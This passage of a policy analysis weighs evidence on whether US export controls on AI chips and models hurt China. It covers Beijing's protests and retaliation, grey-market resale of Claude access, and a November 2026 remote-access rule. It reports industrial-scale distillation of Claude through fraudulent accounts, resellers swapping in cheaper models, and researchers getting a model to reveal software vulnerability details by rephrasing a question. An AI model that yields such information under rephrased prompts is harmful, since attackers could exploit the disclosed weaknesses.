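The third premise is the weakest, because governments object to foreign rules for reasons other than harm. Chinese spokesmen condemn American "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning rules that bind companies outside the United States. A government that considers such rules illegitimate will protest against a harmless one on principle. It may also fear looking weak at home if it lets an American rule pass without comment.

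Beijing may also protest to discourage the next rule. On May 13, 2025, the US Commerce Department warned in new guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would break American export rules. China's commerce ministry condemned the guidance on May 15 and again on May 19. In an account translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a trade professor who advises the ministry, says Washington softened the wording of its press release after the first protest but left the guidance unchanged. The guidance could not have done much damage in the two days before that protest, but protesting may have won Beijing the softer wording.

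Complaints can also help in bargaining. Washington had long insisted that export controls were a matter of national security and not open to negotiation. At talks in London in June 2025, however, it agreed to remove several restrictions, while China agreed to approve qualified applications for export licenses. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had made concessions on export controls in talks with China. Once controls were negotiable, Beijing had a reason to complain about every one of them, because a longer list of grievances gave it more to bargain with.

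The fourth premise fails if the harm falls on someone other than AI developers. A restriction on memory chips can cripple Huawei's chip business while ByteDance rents all the Nvidia chips it needs abroad. Beijing would then lobby because of the harm to Huawei, not because its AI companies were short of computing power.

### When a protest departs from routine

In May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry objected to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and make the Netherlands and Japan follow. It accused Washington of "overstretching" national security and of "malicious blocking and suppression". The bill had not become law, so it had not yet kept any machines out of China. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported nearly the same accusation against a rule that BIS had issued, the remote-access rule of November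 2026. Because the ministry uses the same language about a bill and a finished rule, such a protest has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an analyst can't use it to tell a harmful restriction from a harmless one.

Threats can be routine too. In late September 2025 the commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against a new American rule, and ten days later it announced its broadest rare-earth controls yet. In November 2026, a week after warning of countermeasures against the remote-access rule, it instead extended a suspension of its own mineral controls.

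A private request deserves more weight than a public statement, because officials don't make it to impress Chinese citizens. A complaint about one named product is more informative than one about export controls in general, and an offer to give something up in return is more informative still. Silence can also be a departure from routine if Beijing has always objected in similar circumstances. The analyst then has to ask whether Beijing had a chance to object and whether it had another reason to keep quiet.

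### What Beijing asked for in August 2025

Negotiators can press only a few demands at once, so their choice of demands roughly shows their priorities. In August 2025, with a tariff deadline approaching and a summit possible, Chinese officials told experts in Washington that they wanted the US to ease restrictions on HBM, according to a Financial Times report carried in Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reported that Beijing argued the restrictions made it harder for Chinese firms to build their own AI chips.

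Beijing seems to have worried less about finished chips, since its officials were warning companies off the H20 that same summer. Cui also wrote that Beijing had hoped Washington would relax its restrictions, but that in July and August 2025 it began to put more emphasis on chip security and on protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition.

This ranking makes sense for a government that wants self-reliance, because Nvidia's chips compete with Huawei's, while imported memory goes into Huawei's chips. One insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". Production estimates also suggest that Huawei needs imported memory, since only 16% of the AI chips it was expected to make in 2026 would contain Chinese HBM.

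If Beijing asked for relief from HBM controls to draw attention away from something it wanted more, it risked having the decoy request granted. Suppose finished chips are worth $10 billion to Beijing and HBM relief is worth $4 billion. If Washington has a 30% chance of granting whatever Beijing asks for, asking for HBM relief instead of chips costs Beijing an expected $1.8 billion, which is 30% of the $6 billion difference. If Washington is certain to refuse either request, the decoy costs nothing. Demands are therefore most informative when the other side might agree to them. The Trump administration might have agreed in August 2025, since it had just reversed its H20 ban.

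A government's first demand may not be the thing it wants most, because it also considers what it can get. Suppose relief from controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is worth $10 billion to Beijing and there is a 30% chance Washington would agree to it, while access to the most advanced lithography machines is worth $30 billion but has only a 5% chance. The expected gain is $3 billion for memory and $1.5 billion for the machines, so Beijing would ask for memory first, even though the restriction on machines does it three times as much harm.

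The ranking also doesn't show how much harm the restriction did. HBM could top Beijing's list whether the restriction cut Huawei's output by 10% or by 80%. To estimate that loss, an analyst has to go back to stockpiles and factory output.

### The May 2026 summit

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* notes that AI and semiconductor policy had been widely considered a top priority for the meeting. Afterward, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in an interview reported by Taipei Times (2026), "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting."

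Trump, by contrast, told reporters that the H200 "did come up", according to the Miami Herald. Jensen Huang, who had joined the trip at the last minute, also said that officials from the two sides had discussed it. The accounts may be compatible, because the two presidents could have talked about sales of the chip without talking about American controls. Washington had been willing to license the H200 since January, and the main remaining obstacle was Beijing's own refusal. Greer also said that the controls were "not a major topic", which is weaker than saying that nobody mentioned them.

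Some observers concluded that Beijing no longer needed relief as badly. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the silence partly to "reduced urgency" in Beijing as China moved toward self-sufficiency. But the curbs were hardly hurting Chinese companies less. The premium on a B300 server had risen from about 1.1 in late 2025 to 1.8 in April. On May 20, days after the summit, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that computing power was China's biggest gap with the United States.

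Officials may instead have kept quiet because the controls on finished chips suit their plans. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argued that these controls promote self-reliance by forcing Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips. On this view, Beijing will tolerate the existing rules unless Washington suddenly makes them much stricter. Greer similarly said in World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* that China sees the American technology industry as a threat to its own chipmaking.

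Beijing's other statements that week support the self-reliance explanation. The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing* reports that the foreign ministry stepped up its criticism of the MATCH Act on the morning Trump landed. Limits on equipment, like those on memory, hold Chinese chipmakers back, so a government that wanted self-reliance would protest about the equipment and stay quiet about the chips. If Beijing had stopped needing American technology, it would have had less reason to object to any of these limits.

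Beijing may also have had more urgent business. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February, and China wanted the Strait of Hormuz reopened. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), which compares the two governments' accounts, lists Taiwan and rare earths among the other issues. This explanation also fits the protest against the MATCH Act, because a spokesman can criticize a bill without taking up the presidents' time.

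The American side had its own reasons to avoid the subject. Semafor reported that Huang and Trump had discussed how Huang's presence might bring unwanted scrutiny, and that one person familiar with the talks spoke of "awkward conversations" about chip sales. Before the next summit, in September, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that easing export controls would not be a main topic because China had not bought the chips already on offer (정, 2026, *미·중 정상회담서 '반도체 규제 완화' 빠질 듯⋯AI는 논의*, citing CNBC). Both governments shaped the agenda, so an analyst should not treat it as a statement of what China wants.

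The silence in May has so many possible causes that it should change an analyst's mind only slightly. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the controls hurt China. If she assumes that Beijing would almost certainly bring up harmful controls, she might give silence a probability of 0.1 if the controls hurt China and 0.6 if they don't, and her estimate would fall to 14%. Once she allows for self-reliance, Iran and American reluctance, she might raise the first probability to 0.5, and her estimate would fall only to 45%.

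### Retaliation since 2023

Retaliation costs more than a protest and affects real trade, so it might seem a better measure of harm. The table lists China's main retaliatory steps. The triggers for the first two are inferences from the dates, and the costs are rough judgments based on the trade each step put at risk.

| Date | China's step | Likely trigger | Cost to China | Leverage over the other side |
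|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Bars operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker | October 2022 chip rules and allied controls on chipmaking tools | Low, because other suppliers could replace Micron | Modest, limited to one company's sales |
| July 2023 | Requires export licenses for gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics | Dutch controls on chipmaking tools, published days earlier | Low, because the markets are small | High for gallium, which comes almost entirely from China |
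| December 3, 2024 | Generally bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | American rules on HBM and tools, issued the day before | Low to moderate, from lost American sales | High, though some metal can arrive through third countries |
| April 4, 2025 | Requires licenses for seven rare earths and related magnets | American tariffs of April 2 | Moderate, from lost exports and new foreign competitors | Very high, including over weapons makers |
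| September 13, 2025 | Opens a dumping investigation into American analog chips | 23 Chinese additions to the Entity List the day before | Low, because an investigation blocks nothing at first | Modest |
| October 9, 2025 | Adds five rare earths and extends the controls to some goods made abroad | American ownership rule of September 29 and further listings | Potentially high, because it affects customers worldwide | Very high |
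| November 2025 | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 metals ban for a year | Trade truce with Washington | Low | Keeps the April licenses and the option to resume |
| November 9 and 24, 2026 | Extends the two suspensions by about two months each | Approaching expiry dates | Low | Same as in 2025, with new deadlines in January 2027 |

Beijing does not always admit that a step is retaliation. It cited security when it restricted Micron, but regulators had opened their review of the company on March 31, 2023, the day Japan announced controls on chipmaking tools.

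### Why bigger retaliation need not mean greater harm

The scale of China's retaliation does not reliably measure how much a restriction hurt it, because retaliation also depends on leverage. After the original chip rules of October 2022, Beijing waited almost nine months and then restricted two metals with small markets. After the ownership rule of September 2025, it took ten days to announce controls that reached factories around the world. The ownership rule was a serious measure that extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. By Cui's account, it raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from just over 1,100 to many thousands. But Beijing also had far more leverage in 2025 than in 2022.

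Triolo, a critic of the American controls, writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that China had been developing its rare-earth licensing system since 2022. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Triolo adds that all American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets and that replacing the supply will take years. Beijing could not have used this leverage as precisely in 2022, before it had a system for deciding which foreign customers would get the material.

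China's retaliation can grow because it has stronger replies available, even if the rule it is answering does less harm. Suppose one American rule costs China $10 billion, and China's strongest possible reply would cost the United States $1 billion. A later rule costs China $2 billion, but by then its strongest reply would cost the United States $50 billion. If China uses its strongest reply each time, retaliation grows fiftyfold while the harm to China falls by four fifths. China has continued to prepare. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* mentions an April 2026 regulation, Order No. 834, that authorizes retaliation through more than 15 agencies. A larger response to the next chip rule might therefore only reflect better preparation.

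Retaliation also depends on the wider trade dispute. Triolo describes China's mineral controls as a response to American limits on advanced computing, but Beijing announced the rare-earth license requirements of April 2025 two days after Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, and on the same day it announced an equal tariff on American goods. Washington didn't stop H20 sales until later that month, so that can't have been the cause. The older chip controls may have persuaded Beijing to build the licensing system, but the tariffs prompted Beijing to use it.

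Sometimes the American restriction is the retaliation. In May 2025 Washington told three makers of chip design software to stop serving Chinese customers, and restricted sales of ethane and aircraft technology. Cui cites foreign press reports that Washington was trying to speed up China's slow resumption of rare-earth exports. An analyst who starts the story with the software restriction will take later Chinese moves as evidence that it did harm, while one who starts with the tariffs will see another round in a trade war. American officials said that China's October 2025 export controls came "out of the blue", but Cui counted around 20 new American measures in the weeks before them.

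Restraint is just as hard to interpret. By November 2026, when Beijing extended both suspensions, it had a lot to lose from a new trade war. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders' earlier meetings that year had produced a $30 billion tariff-reduction framework and extended the truce to January 10. *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (The News International, 2026) presented the second extension as an effort to avoid escalation. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls", according to *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026). If she is right, a country can hold back because existing controls hurt it and it fears more of them.

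### Which retaliation is better evidence

A fast reaction is easier to connect to its trigger. When Beijing banned metal sales one day after the American rules on HBM, few other causes were plausible. But companies would not have run short of memory within a day, so such a fast response can reflect only the harm officials expected or a plan they had already prepared. Retaliation that came months later, after Chinese factories had begun to run short, could reflect actual harm, but other disputes might also explain it.

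Retaliation is better evidence that Beijing badly wants a rule gone when it hurts China's own economy. Licensing rare earth exports does less harm than banning them completely, because officials can approve the shipments they want to continue. But each time Beijing restricts these exports, even through licensing, it gives customers another reason to find other suppliers. Triolo expects the United States to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years to replace part of China's mineral supply.

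Retaliation can also be informative when it matches a specific American control, especially if Beijing offers to trade one for the other. China's October 2025 package copied the 50% ownership test in the American ownership rule. That resemblance is weak evidence of harm, because Beijing may have wanted its measure to look like a fair reply. The terms of the truce are more informative. According to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the agreement reached in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025 put both the ownership rule and China's October package on hold. Beijing evidently wanted relief from the ownership rule enough to suspend its broadest mineral controls.

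However, the ownership rule covered companies in many industries and was not mainly about AI chips. After the same meeting, Trump said the two sides had discussed semiconductors but not Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300 (Evertiq, *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table*, 2025). Beijing may have cared less about those chips than about the ownership rule, or it may have thought Washington would never agree to sell them.

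Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular chip rule is already hurting China. During a trade war, she might put the probability of some Chinese retaliation at 0.6 if the rule is hurting China and 0.5 if it isn't. Seeing retaliation would then raise her belief only to 55%. A much rarer reaction would be for China to stop a valuable export, despite heavy losses to its own producers, and offer to resume it only if the United States drops that rule. She might put the probability of this at 0.15 if the rule is hurting China and 0.05 if it isn't, so seeing it would raise her belief from 50% to 75%. Her belief would not rise further because China might accept such losses over a rule that had done little damage so far, if it expected the damage to come later.

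## Reading the resale market for restricted AI models

In December 2026 a smuggled server with Nvidia's best chips cost at least two and a half times as much in China as in the United States. Anthropic does not sell access to its model, Claude, in China, but in the spring of 2026 resellers there offered it for about a tenth of its list price. This low price has causes other than the restriction, and most of them have no equivalent in the chip trade. Reading it the same way as the chip premium would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the restriction makes Claude cheaper for the people it should keep out.

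### Why resold access is cheap

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a trade in which companies outside Anthropic's control pass Chinese customers' requests to Claude and return the answers. The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business. A common rate is 1 yuan for $1 worth of tokens, or 15% of the list price at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Some resellers charge 10% or 5%.

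Chinese developers call the business model "one fish, three meals" because resellers profit from the same customer in three ways. Resellers get access for less than the list price by misusing free credits, student and company discounts, and subscriptions that they divide among many customers. Some accounts are opened with stolen credit cards and cost them almost nothing. They can also send a request to a cheaper model and label the answer as Claude's. They can keep everything their customers send and receive, then sell it as training data or sell it to fraudsters.

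The evidence for these data sales is thinner than for the rest. Several Chinese developers say the real profit comes from the data rather than the fees, but Qian calls systematic sales unverified. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* adds that her account depends largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) offers some later support, reporting Anthropic's finding that Chinese labs had bought users' transcripts from resellers.

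The list price is also a poor basis for comparison. Anthropic charges developers by the token but sells subscriptions at a flat monthly price, and a heavy user of a $200 subscription gets tokens worth far more than $200 at list price. If an American subscriber gets $1,500 worth, he pays 13% of the list price. A Chinese customer who pays a reseller 15% of the list price then pays 1.1 times as much as that subscriber, the same premium as on a B300 server in late 2025.

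Competition from Chinese models also keeps the price of resold access down. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens in April, so access resold at 10% to 15% of that price cost $2.50 to $3.75, about the same as DeepSeek's $3.48. Few customers would pay a reseller much more than that for a service that may be fake or suddenly stop working. Buyers of smuggled chips have no such alternative, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand.

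Chinese restrictions probably add little to the resale price of American models. Unregistered AI services are illegal in China, but Qian reports that most resellers go unpunished and that the government is not especially motivated to keep developers away from American models. Unlike with the H200, an analyst therefore doesn't have to separate the effect of Chinese barriers from that of American ones.

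### What the buyer really pays

A buyer of resold model access can't see which model wrote an answer the way he can inspect a server. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, whose work Qian cites, audited 17 resale services and found widespread substitution. On a multiple-choice medical test, access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 got 37% of the questions right, while Google's own service got 83.82%. Even if the substitute did no better than guessing among four options (25%), it must have supplied about 80% of the answers. This result is for Gemini and may not be typical of resold Claude.

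The following example uses invented numbers. A developer pays a reseller $10 for $100 worth of Claude tokens. Anthropic closes the accounts behind the service, and he loses $20 of his credit. A cheaper model answers 30% of his remaining requests, and he can't use those answers, which leaves $56 worth of real Claude output. Resold access also uses more tokens for the same job, partly because a service that keeps changing accounts loses the stored context that would make repeated text almost free. If he needs 1.5 times as many tokens, he gets only $37 worth of work at Anthropic's prices. Including $5 for his wasted time, that work cost him $15, or 40% of the list price.

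| | As advertised | Moderate problems | Severe problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $100 in credit | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Credit lost when accounts close | None | 20% | 40% |
| Requests a cheaper model answers | None | 30% | 60% |
| Tokens needed for the same work | Normal | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Work done, at list price | $100 | $37 | $12 |
| Cost of wasted time | None | $5 | $5 |
| True price, as share of list price | 10% | 40% | 125% |

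When the problems are severe, the developer pays more than the list price, even though the reseller advertises a 90% discount. The calculation treats the cheaper model's answers as worthless, which overstates the developer's loss on easy tasks, but it also leaves out the loss of privacy. A bank that can't let a stranger keep its code can't get access to Claude at any price, and resellers' prices don't reflect that loss. The restriction may therefore hurt large, careful companies much more than students and hobbyists.

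### Closed accounts and suspect revenue

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to *Claude封号简史*, a history of how Chinese users lose their accounts (袁, 2026). That was nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Anthropic (2025) had reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025.

The total covers account closures worldwide, whatever the reason. Anthropic says it can close accounts for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on supported regions. Sorting the closures by stated reason would not isolate users in China either. 袁 describes a Chinese user who had long expected to lose his account because of where he lived, but Anthropic closed it because its system took him for a minor.

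Closures can also rise without fewer people getting through. If a reseller replaces each account it loses, Anthropic closes 12 of its accounts a year when each lasts a month and 365 when each lasts a day, though the reseller's customers may notice only brief interruptions. Some of the additional closures may be mistakes. Anthropic reversed 3.3% of appealed decisions in the second half of 2025 (1,700 of 52,000) and 10.6% in the first half of 2026 (42,000 of 398,000).

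The revenue figure has the same limitation. It comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock market listing and amended in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that these customers broke Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms. It puts total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.242 billion, so their 5% to 7% share was $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic has a strong reason to be accurate, since investors can sue over false statements in such a filing. But the figure covers customers in every country and excludes anyone Anthropic has not caught. 袁 writes that Chinese users obviously contributed a considerable part of it, which is plausible, but the figure provides no evidence for this.

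Qian points to another possible sign of Chinese use. In April 2026, Singapore led the world in use of Claude per person. Like the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics, this could be Chinese demand recorded in another country. But Singapore is also a rich city full of technology companies, so it might rank high without any Chinese users.

### What copying shows about need

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

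Anthropic later accused Alibaba of copying on a larger scale. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that its first accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The daily average rose from 640,000 in the first accusation to 1.6 million in the second, either because the copying intensified or because Anthropic recognized exchanges it had missed. The number of accounts is an even worse guide to the amount of copying, since the larger figure for exchanges came with far fewer accounts.

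| Figure | What it counts | Specific to China? |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million closed accounts | Breaches of any policy, January to June 2026 | No |
| 5% to 7% of revenue | Customers found in breach, January to September 2026 | No |
| 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges | Copying attributed to three labs in February 2026 | Yes |
| 151 million exchanges | Copying attributed to Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Yes |

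Anthropic says it used network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations to link the February campaigns to specific labs with high confidence. Its best evidence that a lab needed its models comes from MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently wanted to quickly gain abilities that its own models lacked.

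That doesn't show that MiniMax was short of chips. Copying saves time and money for any developer, even one with all the chips it wants. If an analyst puts the probability of copying at 0.95 when the chip controls work and 0.8 when they don't, learning of the copying raises a 50% belief that the controls work to only 54%. The secrecy is also weak evidence about the regional ban, because Anthropic would object to a competitor copying Claude even in an open market, so the competitor would have to hide there too.

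Anthropic argues that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend in significant part on copying American models, and that observers are wrong to take this progress as proof that chip controls have failed. It adds that copying at scale requires advanced chips. Just Security similarly argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. If so, good Chinese models are weaker evidence against the chip controls than they seem. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the labs it accused of copying, and some critics saw the accusation as an attempt to protect its lead.

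The February numbers suggest that the importance of copying varied greatly between companies. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens of output, DeepSeek obtained 750 million tokens, worth less than $19,000 at Anthropic's April price. On the same assumption, MiniMax's tokens would have been worth $1.6 million, and those Alibaba obtained later about $19 million. Text worth $19,000 probably doesn't explain much of DeepSeek's progress, although good examples of reasoning are more useful than ordinary text, and Anthropic may have missed most of the copying. Even the value of Alibaba's tokens would be only about 1% of the revenue from customers found in breach, so most of that revenue probably had nothing to do with copying.

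American security agencies go further than Anthropic. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called copying the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of how much the companies copied but not of what they could have built without copying. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025.

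许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, in an experiment by Anthropic, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained only on summaries of that reasoning. The full reasoning is therefore more valuable to copy than the summaries. But both models learned from Claude, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

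A better test may now be under way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence of a drop of about 90% to 99% in the data that copiers obtain. If copying was essential, Chinese models should improve more slowly relative to American ones in the following months. If they keep pace, Chinese labs either needed Claude less than Anthropic believes or switched to copying less protected models.

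### The June 2026 directive

For two weeks in June 2026, Washington restricted the models themselves. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned the models off for everyone.

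Officials cited security concerns for the order. It was not mainly about China, where Anthropic already refused to sell. Fortune (2026) relayed media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. The department soon allowed release to certain trusted partners, then lifted the controls. Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored access worldwide. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

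Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, concluded that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own hardware, keep downloadable models as a backup and pool resources with neighbors. They don't think most countries can afford to train leading models themselves. Fortune expected foreign customers to move gradually toward models made in their own countries, but saw no real European alternative.

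These are forecasts and recommendations, and an allied ministry canceling a contract with Anthropic would be much stronger evidence. They still help explain China's reactions. The order lasted two weeks and was not aimed at America's allies, yet it led to calls for self-reliance much like those Beijing makes about chips. People can want independence because they have seen that a supplier could cut them off, even if they have lost very little so far. China's drive for self-reliance is therefore poor evidence of how much computing power it has lost.

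The industry also reacted to the prospect of further restrictions. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that such restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. Anthropic also admitted that its compliance measures had not always worked and that outsiders had got around its controls.

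The shutdown was an unusual chance to check the resale market. No reseller could supply Fable 5 while Anthropic had turned it off for everyone, and even after the exemption only trusted partners had it, so anyone who sold "Fable 5" in China during those days was almost certainly selling something else. A researcher who had saved advertisements and test answers from late June could use them to estimate how much of the market is fake. The shutdown apparently did little to stop copying, since the security agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which came out on July 16.

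### Which chip indicators carry over

Raw resale prices are harder to interpret for models than for chips. A high chip price is a sign of scarcity because the smuggler had to buy each physical server and the customer can check it. A low price for Claude may reflect theft, substitution of another model, or the price of DeepSeek. To make the price useful, an analyst would have to buy access from many resellers, test it on the same hard tasks as Anthropic's own service, and calculate the cost per correct answer. A rise in that cost after October would be fairly good evidence that Anthropic's new defenses were working.

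As with chips, the volume of resold model access indicates how much buyers gain from ordinary use, but not how much they gain from copying the model. If enforcers stop half of all smuggled chips, the buyers lose half of that computing power. If Anthropic blocks 90% of copying, the labs may lose much less than 90% of the benefit, because the first examples of a new skill usually teach a model more than later ones. A lab can also keep the outputs it has copied and use them to train every later model. In this respect, copied outputs are more like the weapons designs that Soviet spies collected than like smuggled servers.

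Counts of closed accounts are as weak a measure as counts of arrests, because both depend on how hard someone is looking. Timing is more informative for models than for chips. Nobody can stockpile access to a service, so a company that loses it feels the effect the same day, whereas Huawei could keep building chips for years from stockpiled memory. MiniMax switched to a new model within 24 hours, which shows how quickly users react. An analyst who records resale prices and service quality every day can connect a change to its cause much more closely than one who waits for a server to cross a border.

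The switch to Chinese products is also useful evidence, and in one way it is easier to interpret for models than for chips. Chinese developers can choose between a Chinese model and resold Claude at similar prices, and Beijing does little to stop them from choosing Claude. Those who still pay a stranger for an unreliable service must think Claude does something the Chinese model can't. If they stopped buying it while its price and quality stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that Chinese models had caught up for their purposes, and the restriction would then be doing them very little harm.

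## Combining the evidence: the November 2026 remote-access rule

On November 16, 2026, BIS announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they may not buy. Within ten days, traders, data centers, banks, Nvidia and the Chinese government had all visibly reacted, so an analyst can use most of the indicators together here. The case is easy to get wrong, because several other things were affecting chip prices that month and many news reports relied on the same few people.

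### What the rule does

Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to ship advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or a little over 200 B300s. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

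Linked data centers count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. Operators that were already above it have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one risk future export restrictions, which would cut off a data center's supply of new chips.

The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this licensing requirement if they file monthly reports. Another exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance may therefore be able to keep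 renting chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a large language model.

### Predictions to write down first

The analyst judges whether this rule has an effect by comparing Chinese companies' access to rented computing power with the access they would have had under the laws and company policies of November 15. The rule could fail if customers divided their work among small, unconnected data centers, if they hid who owned them, or if BIS granted licenses freely. It could also make no difference if Nvidia's own policies had already blocked this access.

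| | If the rule bites | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers serving Chinese customers | Sell chips or look for other customers | Keep ordering chips and apply for licenses |
| Rents | Fall outside China and rise inside | Move in the same direction, or hardly at all |
| Smuggled servers | Price rises faster after November 16 | Price follows its earlier trend |
| Chinese AI companies | Cut plans or move money to Chinese chips | Rent from smaller data centers |
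| Beijing | Protests | Protests |
| After February 17 | Companies lose capacity they were using | Operators get licenses or carry on without them |

Because existing services could continue for 90 days, few Chinese companies should have lost computing power in November. The early reactions mostly show what people in the business expected the rule to do.

### The first ten days

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17 but did not name any, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. Such warnings are routine, so this one is almost no evidence of whether the rule works.

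The commercial reactions are more informative. On November 25, CNBC reported that sellers were offering thousands of B300s. As Stan relayed the story, two of CNBC's three sources said the rule was the direct cause, including Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware. The two sources other than Duhamel said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies.

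Bloomberg reported the same day that Asian data centers were looking for American customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) names its source as Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing power. Jain said data centers serving Tencent and other Chinese companies had spare capacity, but would not name the sellers.

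On November 26, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that the halt might last only until the companies work out how to comply. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), the Financial Times also reported that banks had halted about $500 million in loans to a company called Aolani.

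These actions are costly to the people taking them. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper cited in Stan's article on rents, so an operator who sells a B300 now may be unable to replace it until summer. He would probably keep it if he expected to get a license or find another customer soon. A bank can usually read a borrower's contracts before it lends, so its refusal may reflect knowledge that outsiders lack. However, the shipment halt also affects Southeast Asian companies with no Chinese customers. Their losses are a cost of the rule but not evidence that it constrains China.

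The resold chips could also end up in China. B300 servers sell for far more in Shenzhen than in the United States, which will tempt some sellers to send them there. If smugglers brought in 2,000 of the chips, Chinese companies would own hardware they had planned to rent. The rule would have raised their costs without taking away that computing power.

### Rents that moved in opposite directions

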